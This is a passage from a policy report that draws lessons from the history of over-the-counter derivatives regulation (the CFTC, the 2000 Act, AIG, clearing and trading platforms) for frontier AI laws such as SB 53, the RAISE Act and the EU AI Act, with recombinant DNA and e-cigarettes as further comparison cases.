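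Counterparties' names are essential in exposure reports. By 1998, five large securities firms were reporting to the CFTC every quarter under their voluntary framework. The reports listed each firm's twenty largest derivatives exposures but omitted the counterparties' names. If three firms had each listed a $500 million exposure, the CFTC could not have known whether all three were exposed to the same company.

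The newer records include names, but no single agency automatically sees them all. When Du, Gadgil and colleagues wrote *Counterparty Risk and Counterparty Choice in the Credit Default Swap Market* (2015) at the Federal Reserve, the Fed could see a credit default swap only if it regulated one of the parties or the company whose default the swap covered. Regulators who divide the data in this way have to arrange for someone to look at all of it together.

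The public also gets a version of the records without names, which helps customers judge whether a dealer's price is fair. Loon and Zhong (2016), in *Does Dodd-Frank affect OTC transaction costs and liquidity?*, matched these reports to dealers' quotes for swaps on indexes of many companies and found that trading became easier and cheaper after the reports became public. Compulsory clearing of some of these swaps began within months, so public reporting may not explain all of the improvement.

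Collateral reduces a risk that reporting only reveals. Daily payments keep debts from piling up, but if the losing side fails, the other needs time to replace the contract, and prices may move in the meantime. A deposit made at the start covers losses from such a move. Suppose a seller of protection pays everything it owes on Friday and fails over the weekend. Its customer needs a week to find a new seller, by which time the same protection costs $3 million more. If the customer holds a $4 million deposit, it keeps $3 million and returns the rest.

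Murphy thinks AIG's crisis could not happen today because of the collateral rules for private swaps. Murphy is right about the clauses that made so much collateral due on the day of a downgrade. But Du and colleagues point out that a firm in trouble can still delay payment by disputing a contract's value or using a grace period. The protection is also expensive. According to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), leading firms held $1.6 trillion of collateral against uncleared derivatives at the end of 2025, including $524.7 billion in deposits.

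### Central clearing

Because a clearing house stands between every buyer and seller, it can cancel debts that run in a circle. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million, B owes C the same, and C owes A the same. If A fails, B may be unable to pay C. If all three clear their contracts, nobody owes anything.

When a member fails owing money, the clearing house first uses that member's deposits. It can then draw on a fund that all members have paid into, and ask the surviving members for more. Akari, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues (2018) describe these layers in *The Impact of Central Clearing on the Market* and test how clearing affected the prices of single-company credit default swaps, which American firms may clear but do not have to.

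Buyers should pay more for protection if they are more confident that the seller will pay. Loon and Zhong (2014), in *The impact of central clearing on counterparty risk, liquidity, and trading*, found that prices did rise when clearing began, and depended less on the dealer's financial health. They also found that trading became easier and more active.

However, the swaps that moved into clearing were already among the most heavily traded, which could distort the comparison. Akari and colleagues therefore matched companies whose swaps moved into clearing between 2009 and 2015 with similar companies whose swaps did not. In their main estimate, prices rose by 19 basis points (0.19 percentage points), or $19,000 a year on $10 million of protection. Estimates over shorter periods ranged from 8 to 18 basis points. The researchers found no improvement in how easily people could trade.

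Du and colleagues used confidential trade records from 2010 to 2013 and found the opposite on price. Cleared trades were cheaper than uncleared trades made at the same time, and prices did not jump when clearing began. They conclude that buyers avoid risky sellers rather than demand a discount from them. Buyers were also less selective about a dealer's credit when the trade would soon go to a clearing house.

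The studies disagree about price, but two of them suggest that clearing made buyers worry less about the dealer. None could test whether a clearing house would survive the failure of several large members at once.

The CFTC pointed out in 1998 that clearing concentrates risk in the clearing house, which may therefore need closer oversight than any single dealer. Murphy describes a concentrated system in which one clearing house dominates interest-rate swaps and one group dominates credit default swaps. Customers who are not members must clear through a bank, and in the United States the five largest providers of this service have held more than 60 percent of customers' deposits since the CFTC began counting. If one of them failed, the others probably could not take over all its customers, and the clearing house might have to close out large, risky positions in an already falling market.

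Murphy's main complaint is that governments never explained what they wanted to achieve by requiring customers to use clearing houses. If they wanted to protect firms from each other's defaults, collateral on private contracts might have been enough. If they wanted to simplify the web of contracts among dealers, only dealers needed to clear. Some customers, such as pension funds, pose little danger but hold little cash, so they struggle to meet the clearing house's daily demands for it. The European Union repeatedly postponed the requirement for them.

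The thresholds have a similar weakness. In the European Union, a firm could have to clear once its credit derivatives reached a notional amount of €1 billion, regardless of their risk. Murphy suggests basing the thresholds on the deposit the contracts require, which reflects their risk. Murphy also suspects that regulators borrowed the clearing requirement from futures markets without asking whether it suited swaps. A senior central banker in Australia said that consistency with other countries had been an important reason for adopting it there.

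These objections are strong against compulsory clearing for customers but much weaker against clearing among dealers, for which Murphy accepts there is a clear case. A regulator could have started with the dealers, watched how the clearing houses coped, and required customers to clear only if they turned out to pose a danger.

### Trading platforms

Platform rules address overcharging, and would not have fixed the problems at AIG. Before these rules, a customer typically asked one dealer at a time for a price. On the new American platforms, customers had to send each request to at least two dealers at once, and from October 2014 to at least three. They could also trade against a list of open offers.

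Benos and colleagues studied 628,896 trades in interest-rate swaps between January 2013 and September 2014. The rule covered standard dollar and euro swaps, but only those involving an American party. Most traders in euro swaps were not American, so those swaps served as a comparison group. Prices for the same dollar swap on the same day became 12 to 19 percent less scattered, relative to euro swaps. Benos and colleagues estimate that this saved customers $3 million to $6 million a day.

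The results were weaker when they compared dollar swaps covered by the rule with dollar swaps outside it, which they think is because better prices spread from one group to the other. Platforms also chose which swaps the rule would cover, and picked those already traded most. But the number of dealers that American customers used rose, which supports the explanation that dealers had to compete harder.

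### Whether the market left or shrank

Opponents of regulation warned in 1998 that it would drive the swaps business abroad. The platform rule is a good test of that warning because the United States introduced it about four years before Europe did. Benos and colleagues found that some business did move. Trades between American and foreign dealers fell from 20 percent to 5 percent of daily trading in euro swaps, because dealers with offices on both sides of the Atlantic shifted their trading with each other to their European branches. The researchers suggest that the dealers wanted to keep new competitors out.

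Neither customer trading nor trading in dollar swaps moved in the same way. According to ISDA, 61 percent of the interest-rate trading recorded in the United States, the EU and Britain in the second half of 2025 was reported under American rules. The warning was therefore right about only one profitable part of the market. An American rule in 1999 might have driven away more business, because no G20 agreement then committed other countries to similar rules.

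The other warning was that regulation would stifle the market. ISDA put the notional amount of all OTC derivatives at $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, more than ten times the Working Group's figure for 1998. The contracts had a gross market value of $22.8 trillion, or $3.4 trillion after firms set gains against losses with each counterparty. BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) reported a notional amount 16 percent higher than a year earlier, the largest yearly rise since 2008, though the BIS also surveyed more dealers than usual.

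At the end of 2025, clearing houses were one party to 78.8 percent of interest-rate derivatives and 70.2 percent of credit default swaps. These shares can overstate how much firms clear, because one cleared trade between two dealers becomes two contracts with the clearing house. Adjusting for this, ISDA estimates that firms cleared at least 64.9 percent of interest-rate derivatives and 54.0 percent of credit default swaps.

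The market for credit default swaps, however, shrank from about $58 trillion in 2007 to $11 trillion in 2025. Part of the fall came from trade compression, which harms no one. But *Market-Making Costs and Liquidity* (2019) also reports that dealers traded fewer swaps on single companies with their customers between 2010 and 2016, and held smaller inventories of contracts. Banks also faced stricter capital rules in those years, so the derivatives rules may not have been the cause.

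A regulator that makes a market safer may lose a source of warnings as a side effect. Prices of credit default swaps used to reveal trouble at a company before the rating agencies acted. *Do Credit Default Swaps Still Lead?* (2024), a study from the US Office of Financial Research, concludes that since the reforms these prices have contained less private information ahead of downgrades. According to the study, trading in single companies became more expensive compared with trading in indexes, so investors had less reason to research each company.

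### Warnings or temporary rules

Regulators can also influence an industry without a formal rule, by giving a speech, sending a letter or publishing advice about what they would find unacceptable. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu argues that such warnings are often the best approach when an industry is new and changing quickly. Firms that fear a binding rule have a reason to respond, and an agency can drop a mistaken warning more easily than it can repeal a rule. Wu thinks such warnings are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

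Nathan Cortez, another law professor, replied in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that an agency's early caution can become a habit of not regulating. In Cortez's main example, the US Food and Drug Administration circulated a draft policy on medical software in 1987, never finalized it, and withdrew it in 2005. Cortez recommends binding rules that expire or that the agency must revisit by a set date. An agency that prefers to start with threats should plan to replace them with binding rules before long.

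The history of derivatives has an example for each side. Timothy Geithner's informal approach to the backlog of unsigned trades worked in 2005 because it involved a few firms and one problem, and anyone could count the late confirmations. The voluntary framework of 1995 was a response to a much vaguer demand, left out insurers, and allowed reports without names.

Wu's approach therefore suits a specific task that a few firms can finish and outsiders can check. For an open-ended danger, Cortez has the better argument, and a temporary reporting requirement fits well because it is easy to end if the reports prove useless.

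### AI laws and proposals on the same scale

AI companies' safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of those promises legal duties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do | Strongest power |
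|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
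| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models against theft, report incidents | Withdrawal of a model from the market; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal to Congress | Assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company | Government power to block risky training |

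The two state laws are among the lighter measures, along with record-keeping, internal controls and reporting. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California also requires those developers to submit risk summaries to the state for models they use only internally, which the public would otherwise know little about. It does not require outside testing, but developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have barred the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

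The CFTC's list did not include whistleblower protection, which costs very little. Someone like the accounting executive who resigned from AIG's swaps unit in 2007 can tell a regulator what a company's reports leave out.

The EU's rules are stricter because they require developers to reduce the risks they find and allow the European Commission, the EU's executive, to test models itself. The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, but not these rules. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may never use its power to take a model off the market, but having it lets officials respond to a bad report without waiting years for a new law. American regulators had no such power over AIG's swaps.

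Amodei's plan is the most burdensome of the four. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but so would its rivals, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Congress therefore has a reason to write its own version that exempts developers below a certain size.

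Murphy's question about clearing also applies to the proposed wait, since Congress would need to state what the time is for. If the purpose is to let outsiders examine the model, the length is about right, since METR's study at Anthropic took 77 days. But a wait will achieve little unless evaluators can start on the first day, with access to the model and the company's data, so Congress would have to fund them and arrange their access before the first wait began.

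## Keeping the power to change course

Starting with a light measure makes sense only if somebody can tighten it later. Until December 2000, the CFTC could have changed the conditions on most swaps by writing a new rule. The 2000 Act took that power away, so if swaps turned out to need regulation, Congress would have to pass another law.

### What the Act forbade

In the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), the U.S. Congress excluded swaps between banks and other large parties from almost all of the futures law and provided that the CFTC "shall not exercise regulatory authority" over them. The definition of these swaps expressly included credit swaps. Other provisions excluded financial swaps between large parties that were not banks. Dean Kloner's (2001) law journal summary of the Act lists the people and firms that could use the exclusions. Under the list's terms, the CFTC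 could add others but not remove anyone.

Since 1993 the CFTC had exempted swaps while keeping its authority to prosecute fraud and manipulation. Michael Greenberger, a law professor who had run a CFTC division under Born, points out in *The Role of Derivatives in the Financial Crisis* (2010) that the Act preserved that authority for energy and metals swaps but not for financial ones. He concludes that "almost no law applied to this market". That goes too far, because bank supervisors could still examine the banks that dealt in swaps, and the SEC could still prosecute fraud in swaps based on securities.

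However, the SEC could do little before a fraud came to light. The section of the U.S. Code on *Swap agreements* (2011) barred it from requiring reports or records as a precaution against fraud in these swaps. The law also barred it from registering the swaps, or even "recommending, or suggesting" registration.

The Act also overrode state laws against gambling and bucket shops, which are businesses that take customers' bets on prices without buying or selling anything in the market. It left general fraud laws in place. An amendment note in the U.S. Code shows that the 1992 law had already overridden the same state laws for any contract the CFTC exempted. But that override depended on an exemption whose terms the CFTC could change, and the new override did not. The 1992 override probably never covered credit default swaps on a company's bonds, since the CFTC had no power to exempt them.

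Neither override mentions insurance law, so their wording does not establish that the Act also kept state insurance regulators from overseeing credit default swaps, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission believed. The 2010 reform did expressly forbid states to regulate swaps as insurance.

A further clause, which the Working Group had recommended, kept a swap enforceable even if it failed to meet the terms of its exclusion.

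Congress ordered one study, giving the agencies a year to report on swaps for people too small to qualify for the exclusions, but it did not order a study of the market it had just excluded.

### Does the difference matter?

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets had told Congress in 1999 that excluding swaps from the futures law did not rule out regulating them later, and that its members would "continue to monitor" the market. A year later, the Act took away much of the power that two of the group's four members would have needed to monitor it.

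Defenders of the Act say it changed little. In *Rural Utilities Service Broadband Loan Program*, a Senate speech about energy trading despite its title, Thad Cochran (2003) argued that Congress had only written a 1993 exemption into law, "largely without change". The Heritage Foundation's *The Myth of Financial Market Deregulation* similarly argues that critics have wrongly called most such laws deregulation.

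This comparison is mostly fair for interest-rate swaps but wrong about energy, Cochran's subject. Jickling records that the 1993 energy exemption covered only firms in the energy business that negotiated their contracts and held them until they expired. The Act let large parties with no energy business make private energy swaps, and let energy firms and dealers trade on electronic platforms. The comparison also leaves out that the CFTC could have revised the 1993 exemptions itself.

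Regulators can use a power late, so keeping it could have helped even though the CFTC would probably not have used it before 2005. Goldman Sachs was demanding collateral from AIG by August 2007. With the power to ask large sellers for their records, the SEC could have started finding out that month who depended on AIG. That would not have cancelled any contract, but it would have given the government a year to prepare. Instead, in September 2008, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress that the market was a "regulatory blackhole" and needed immediate legislation.

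Businesses have good reason to want a firm promise from the government that an agency won't void a ten-year contract in its third year. Congress met that need by making existing contracts enforceable. It could have stopped there and left regulators free to set terms for future contracts.

### Why no correction came

Congress could have reversed itself at any time, and some senators tried. After Enron's bankruptcy, Dianne Feinstein proposed putting energy derivatives back under the CFTC, with reporting and capital requirements. CBS News' *Enron-Inspired Measure Fails* reports that Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who led the opposition, told colleagues that every bank, securities company and insurance company opposed the measure, as did federal market regulators. In April 2002 Feinstein won 48 of the 60 votes she needed to end debate. The Senate rejected a second version 55 to 44 in June 2003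 and a third that November.

Senators Richard Lugar and Tom Harkin, who had led the Agriculture Committee when Congress passed the Act, proposed broader rules for OTC markets in 2002. The Working Group's members replied in a letter, which Cochran put into the record, that they did not believe "a public policy case exists" for the change and that disclosure would expose dealers' valuable ideas to copying. They sent another letter opposing Feinstein's second version in 2003. Of the four officials who had promised in 1999 to keep watching the market, only Alan Greenspan was still in office to sign.

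The 2003 letter also cited cases that regulators had brought against Enron and other energy traders since the first letter as proof that existing powers were enough. Those cases showed that the government could punish manipulation after the fact, but not that it could have foreseen it. Cochran went further, arguing that the CFTC should not collect reports on large positions in these markets because it had authority there only to act after the fact, a limit the Act itself had imposed. Once a law has removed a regulator's power, people can cite the missing power as a reason not to restore it.

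Supporters could also point out that the Act was new. In the June 2003 debate, one senator complained that the rules were only two and a half years old, according to the Congressional Record. The industry also had money to make its case. Born cites the crisis commission's finding that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, though much of that concerned other subjects.

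Congress did have a regular occasion to reconsider the law, because the act that created the CFTC requires Congress to renew the agency's authority periodically. Renewal bills are the usual way to change derivatives law, and the 2000 Act was one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Reauthorization*, both chambers considered renewal in 2005 and 2006 but enacted nothing. The expiry date should have been on the exclusions rather than on the agency's authorization. When the authorization lapsed, both the agency and the exclusions continued, so supporters of the existing law had no reason to hurry.

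### The change of 2008

The 2000 Act contained one mild trigger for closer oversight. The CFTC could make an electronic energy platform publish some price and volume data if the platform came to play a significant part in setting prices, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The Act had no such trigger for credit swaps.

In October 2007 the CFTC reported that the trigger was too weak. The largest platform, IntercontinentalExchange, traded natural gas contracts with a notional amount of $2.7 trillion that year, close to the volume on the regulated New York exchange. The same large traders used both, so the CFTC could not properly monitor the New York exchange without seeing trading on the platform.

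In May 2008, Congress strengthened the trigger for oversight in a farm bill that it passed over the president's veto. As Jickling explains, the CFTC could now regulate a contract on a platform if, for example, the contract traded enough to affect other prices or served as a reference for them. The platform then had to watch for manipulation, limit speculators' positions and publish prices daily, and the CFTC received daily reports on large positions.

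The trigger did not apply to swaps negotiated between two parties. The CFTC said its staff's experience did not suggest that these swaps had much effect on prices elsewhere. Jickling found it unclear why information useful in one market would be useless in the other, since the same dealers traded in both. The repair covered the part of the market that had already caused a scandal, and AIG failed four months later in another part.

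### Ways to leave room for a change of mind

Legislators who are not ready to regulate can still write provisions into the law that keep regulation possible later. The table shows how five such provisions might have looked in 2000.

| Provision | In the 2000 Act, for example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date (sunset clause) | The exclusion covers only swaps signed before 2006 | Congress renews it without looking |
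| Scheduled review | The agencies report on credit swaps every two years | Nobody acts on the report |
| Trigger | The CFTC regains authority over any kind of swap that passes a set size | The measure misses the danger |
| Reserve power | The SEC may require collateral on new swaps if it finds a threat to the financial system | The SEC never uses it |
| Power to demand information | Any large seller of swaps must answer regulators' questions | Regulators ask the wrong questions |

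If an exemption has an expiry date, its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. Feinstein's 48 votes were 12 short of the number needed to end debate on her amendment. But 41 senators are enough to keep debate going, so the same 48 could have blocked a bill to renew an expiring exemption. Some of them would surely have given way rather than let the exemption lapse, but they could still have asked for something in return, such as reports from dealers.

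Five years is a long time in a fast-growing market, however. Credit default swaps roughly doubled every year, which means 32-fold growth in five years. AIG had largely stopped selling protection on subprime mortgages before an exclusion ending in 2006 would have expired. A trigger based on size would have worked sooner, and a law can contain both an expiry date and a size trigger.

The power to demand information should come first, because the other provisions depend on it. Without data, reviewers would have little to report, and regulators could not tell whether a trigger had been met. This power also costs firms very little until a regulator uses it.

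### Romano and Coffee on expiry dates

Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* makes the best-known case for expiry dates in financial law. Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It adopts ready-made solutions that fit badly, and American checks and balances then make them hard to repeal. Under Romano's proposal, as The Regulatory Review describes it, such laws would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed them, and Congress would judge them by criteria it had set at the start. Romano writes that expiry "loosens the institutional stickiness of the status quo". *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021) adds that markets keep innovating while the law stays the same.

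John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crisis is usually the only time reform can pass. Banks are organized and lobby all year, while the public is scattered and pays attention only after a crash. Rules therefore tighten after a crisis and loosen as memories fade. On this view, an expiry date gives the industry a scheduled chance to end a reform once the public has stopped paying attention.

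The history of the 2000 Act supports part of each argument. Romano is right that laws are hard to undo, but Congress passed this one in a boom, after hearings and a long study, and it proved just as hard to change as a crisis law. Coffee's account fits the votes on energy. Support for Feinstein's amendment peaked four months after Enron's bankruptcy and had fallen by four votes 14 months later, though an election and a rewrite of the amendment may explain some of the fall.

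Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about laws that restrict an industry. For exemptions, Coffee's objection to expiry dates becomes a reason to have them, because the organized industry must go to Congress and justify what it wants to keep. When a protection expires, the scattered public has to make the case for renewing it. The safest general practice is to put expiry dates on exemptions and schedule reviews of protections.

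This is a problem for early rules, which are easier to justify if they are temporary. Legislators could get around it by having a rule expire together with an exemption the industry wants to keep. Suppose the 2000 Act had excluded swaps from regulation, required large sellers to report their positions, and ended both provisions on the same day. Dealers who wanted the exclusion renewed would then have had to accept a bill that also renewed the reporting requirement.

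### One national rule for AI

Federal policymakers have repeatedly sought to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a national law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a national rule for frontier AI by early December 2026.

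The states have gone further. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will start approving and overseeing organizations that verify AI risks.

The case for a single national rule is strong. Developers sell the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up deciding for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. Conflicting duties also cost money without making anybody safer, as when a developer has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, on different forms and under different definitions. Start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and diplomats needed to deal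 with risks such as a foreign state stealing a model. Swaps benefited from uniformity too, since a gambling law in one state could otherwise have threatened contracts between national firms.

However, the state laws on frontier models are similar so far, and New York revised its law to bring it closer to California's. States can also act while Congress is stuck, and other legislators can see how their rules work. The Illinois audit requirement is a useful test of a rule Congress may later want to copy.

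The swaps record suggests that the main danger is overriding state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The 2000 Act set aside state gambling laws for swaps and barred the federal regulators from acting. The House's ten-year ban would have had much the same effect on AI. A law that replaces state rules with working federal ones is much easier to defend. Congress could, for instance, let the override take effect only when the federal rules are in force and have it expire after a few years unless renewed.

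Overrides can also reach products that nobody had in mind. The CFTC (2026) has sued New York to stop the state from applying its gambling laws to Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated company that lets people bet on events such as elections and games. The complaint relies on the CFTC's exclusive authority over futures and swaps on regulated exchanges, which Congress granted in 1974 with futures on farm goods and interest rates in mind.

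### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. The override in the 2000 Act was more precise, since it named two kinds of state law and spared general fraud laws. Readers of the new draft should check whether it has a similar list and what the federal government would do in place of each law on it.

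The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Some protection of this kind is reasonable. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Companies treated this way have good reason to want a judge and a published standard. So does the public, because a government that can block a model through private pressure can also drop its objections in private.

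But it is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when it builds up slowly. In 2005 nobody could have shown a court that AIG was about to fail. By September 2008 anyone could have, but AIG had signed the contracts long before. The evidence about an AI model would also come mostly from its developer. METR, which had more access than any court would start with, doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk.

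Drawing on the financial crisis, Philipp Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that regulators need authority to act before harm occurs, based on assessments of future risk. Regulators with that authority will sometimes block a safe product. Congress could limit the damage by requiring stronger evidence for longer delays. For example, it could let an agency hold back an AI model for 30 days on reasonable grounds for concern, but require stronger evidence and a court's approval to extend the delay.

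### Europe's postponement

The European Union passed the AI Act and then delayed part of it. The Act's strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. Paech reports that by May 2026, EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone them, in some cases until 2028. The postponement does not affect the separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

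The duties were delayed because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and those standards were late. Without them, nobody would have known how to comply, and the duties would have produced little but paperwork. Postponing a duty also differs from forbidding it, because the rules remain in the law and will take effect on the new dates unless legislators vote again. Under the 2000 Act, by contrast, nothing would happen without a new vote. Coffee would probably expect the industry to ask for another postponement in 2027.

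Systems already in use before the new deadlines are exempt, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Paech objects that a longer delay lets more systems become established before the rules apply. It also gives companies a reason to release a system just before the deadline and then avoid improving it.

The CFTC made a similar promise in 1998, when it said that new rules would cover only future swaps. That exemption would have ended as the existing swaps expired, but a hiring system can stay in use for as long as its owner likes. European legislators could end their exemption in a similar way by giving older systems a fixed period, perhaps three years after the deadline, to comply or shut down.

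## How far the comparison with AI holds

People remember over-the-counter derivatives because some of them helped cause a disaster. Historians rarely study technologies that regulators left alone and that did no harm, so a reader who looks only at derivatives may conclude that regulators should always act sooner. Two other cases help test that conclusion. American scientists restricted research on recombinant DNA before it had hurt anyone, and the government later loosened the rules. Binding federal rules on e-cigarettes took effect only after millions of Americans had started using the products.

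### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with a virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object because he worried that the virus's genes could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a worldwide pause in such experiments. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work, six months after they had stopped.

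Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of recombinant DNA research. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that defined four levels of laboratory, with airlocks and protective clothing required at the strictest level. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed. Fredrickson preferred guidelines, partly because NIH could revise them more easily as the science changed.

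In January 1979 NIH eased the rules for experiments with *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, because none had caused harm. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the new rules also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By about 1982 NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this caution set the research back by two or three years at most. The estimate is plausible because the rules loosened quickly once they began to change, though Walters may be inclined to defend the committee. Fredrickson writes that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar also "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Walters thinks the main mistake may have been that the 1976 guidelines had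 no clear process for revision, so proposing a change could look like a violation.

Researchers followed the NIH guidelines partly because they feared losing the agency's funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke them by attempting gene therapy on two patients abroad without permission. NIH's penalties affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no agency could enforce a voluntary guideline on them this way.

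### E-cigarettes

In 2008 and 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to block imports of e-cigarettes as unapproved drug products. A federal appeals court ruled in December 2010 that the FDA could regulate them only as tobacco products, unless sellers made medical claims. In 2011 the FDA announced that it would regulate them as tobacco products, but its rule did not take effect until August 2016. Products already on the market could stay on sale while their makers applied for approval, and the FDA postponed the application deadline from 2018 to 2022. A judge later moved it up to 2020.

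In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high school students who reported using an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 27.5 percent in 2019, then fell to 7.8 percent by 2024. Many teenagers became dependent on nicotine in those years, and some of them would probably have avoided it if the rules had come earlier.

But delay also had benefits. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, finds that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do. If the FDA had won in court in 2010, it might have kept a useful product from adult smokers for years. Rules on flavors, marketing and sales to minors would have dealt with the problem with fewer drawbacks. The case is an imperfect example of a regulator that waited too long, because the FDA tried to act early and a court stopped it.

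### What a handful of cases cannot show

These cases do not show how often early action is worthwhile. Suppose regulators leave 100 technologies alone and two of them cause disasters. Both had grown fast and were hard for outsiders to understand. If 20 of the 98 harmless technologies shared those features, the chance of disaster for a technology with them is 2 in 22, or about 9 percent. If 80 did, the chance is 2 in 82, or about 2.4 percent. With the invented costs from the earlier worked example, a 9 percent chance justifies full oversight and a 2.4 percent chance justifies only reporting. Someone who studies only the disasters cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

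Each case also happened only once. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people feared, but in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger, so the good outcome proves neither that the caution was a mistake nor that the guidelines prevented an accident. None of the three cases involves a technology that regulators restricted early, for no good reason, under rules that nobody managed to repeal. Such cases may be common but overlooked, because people seldom notice a product that never reached the market.

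The cases are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often they do. For example, rules can limit the evidence available for revising them, as they did for recombinant DNA, and products already on sale are hard to remove, as the FDA found.

### Paech's case for the likeness

Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, go much further than this. Using eighteen case studies of the financial crisis and of digital finance, they identify six problems for regulators:

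- Firms know more than their supervisors.
- Supervisors fail to recognize risks to the whole system.
- Rules adapt slowly.
- The timing of an intervention limits what regulators can do later.
- Rules may not achieve what they are meant to.
- Countries have to coordinate.

They find that governments face the same problems in the digital economy and that solving them will take resources on the scale of the reforms after 2008. Paech calls the parallels "structural, not cosmetic".

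OTC derivatives and AI are most clearly alike in their reliance on a few firms. A small group of dealers did much of the OTC business in the 1990s, and today a few companies supply the chips, cloud computing and models that many others depend on. Paech points out that institutions using the same models and data tend to act in the same way at the same time. Kolt and colleagues add that a defect in one model can affect every product built on it, so failures may happen together, as they did with AIG's swaps on mortgage debt.

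Industry also has most of the expertise in both cases. AIG's supervisor did not understand the company's swaps, and METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access.

The comparison is weaker on opacity. AIG knew which contracts it had signed, so regulators could have learned about them by asking. An AI developer often does not know what its model can do until somebody tests it, and may not know even then. Reporting rules are therefore less useful for AI unless they also require testing.

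Opponents of regulation warn about foreign competition, as they did in 1998. William Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, argues in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation* (2026) that federal control of AI would give China "an unassailable lead". The American platform rules for swaps drove only one part of the business abroad, but that is modest reassurance about AI, because people in 1998 feared losing fees and jobs to London, whereas the fear about China is that a rival power will have stronger military and hacking tools. The argument has some force against a long delay that only one country observes, but much less against reporting and testing, which need not slow a company down much.

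Paech also takes from finance the principle that regulators should treat activities alike if they serve the same purpose and carry the same risks, whatever the law calls them. Under this principle, New York's insurance department would have asked in 2000 whether sellers of credit default swaps were taking on an insurer's risks, and not only how the contracts paid out.

Paech and Cohen chose finance partly because it had a crisis, so their comparison has the same selection problem as this report's. Their comparison also covers the whole digital economy, including online platforms, not just frontier AI. They expect digital technology to be harder to govern than finance because it changes faster, spans many industries and becomes entrenched sooner. Paech adds that financial supervisors agreed on stability as a goal, while governments disagree about how to balance privacy, competition, free expression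 and innovation.

### Where AI differs from swaps

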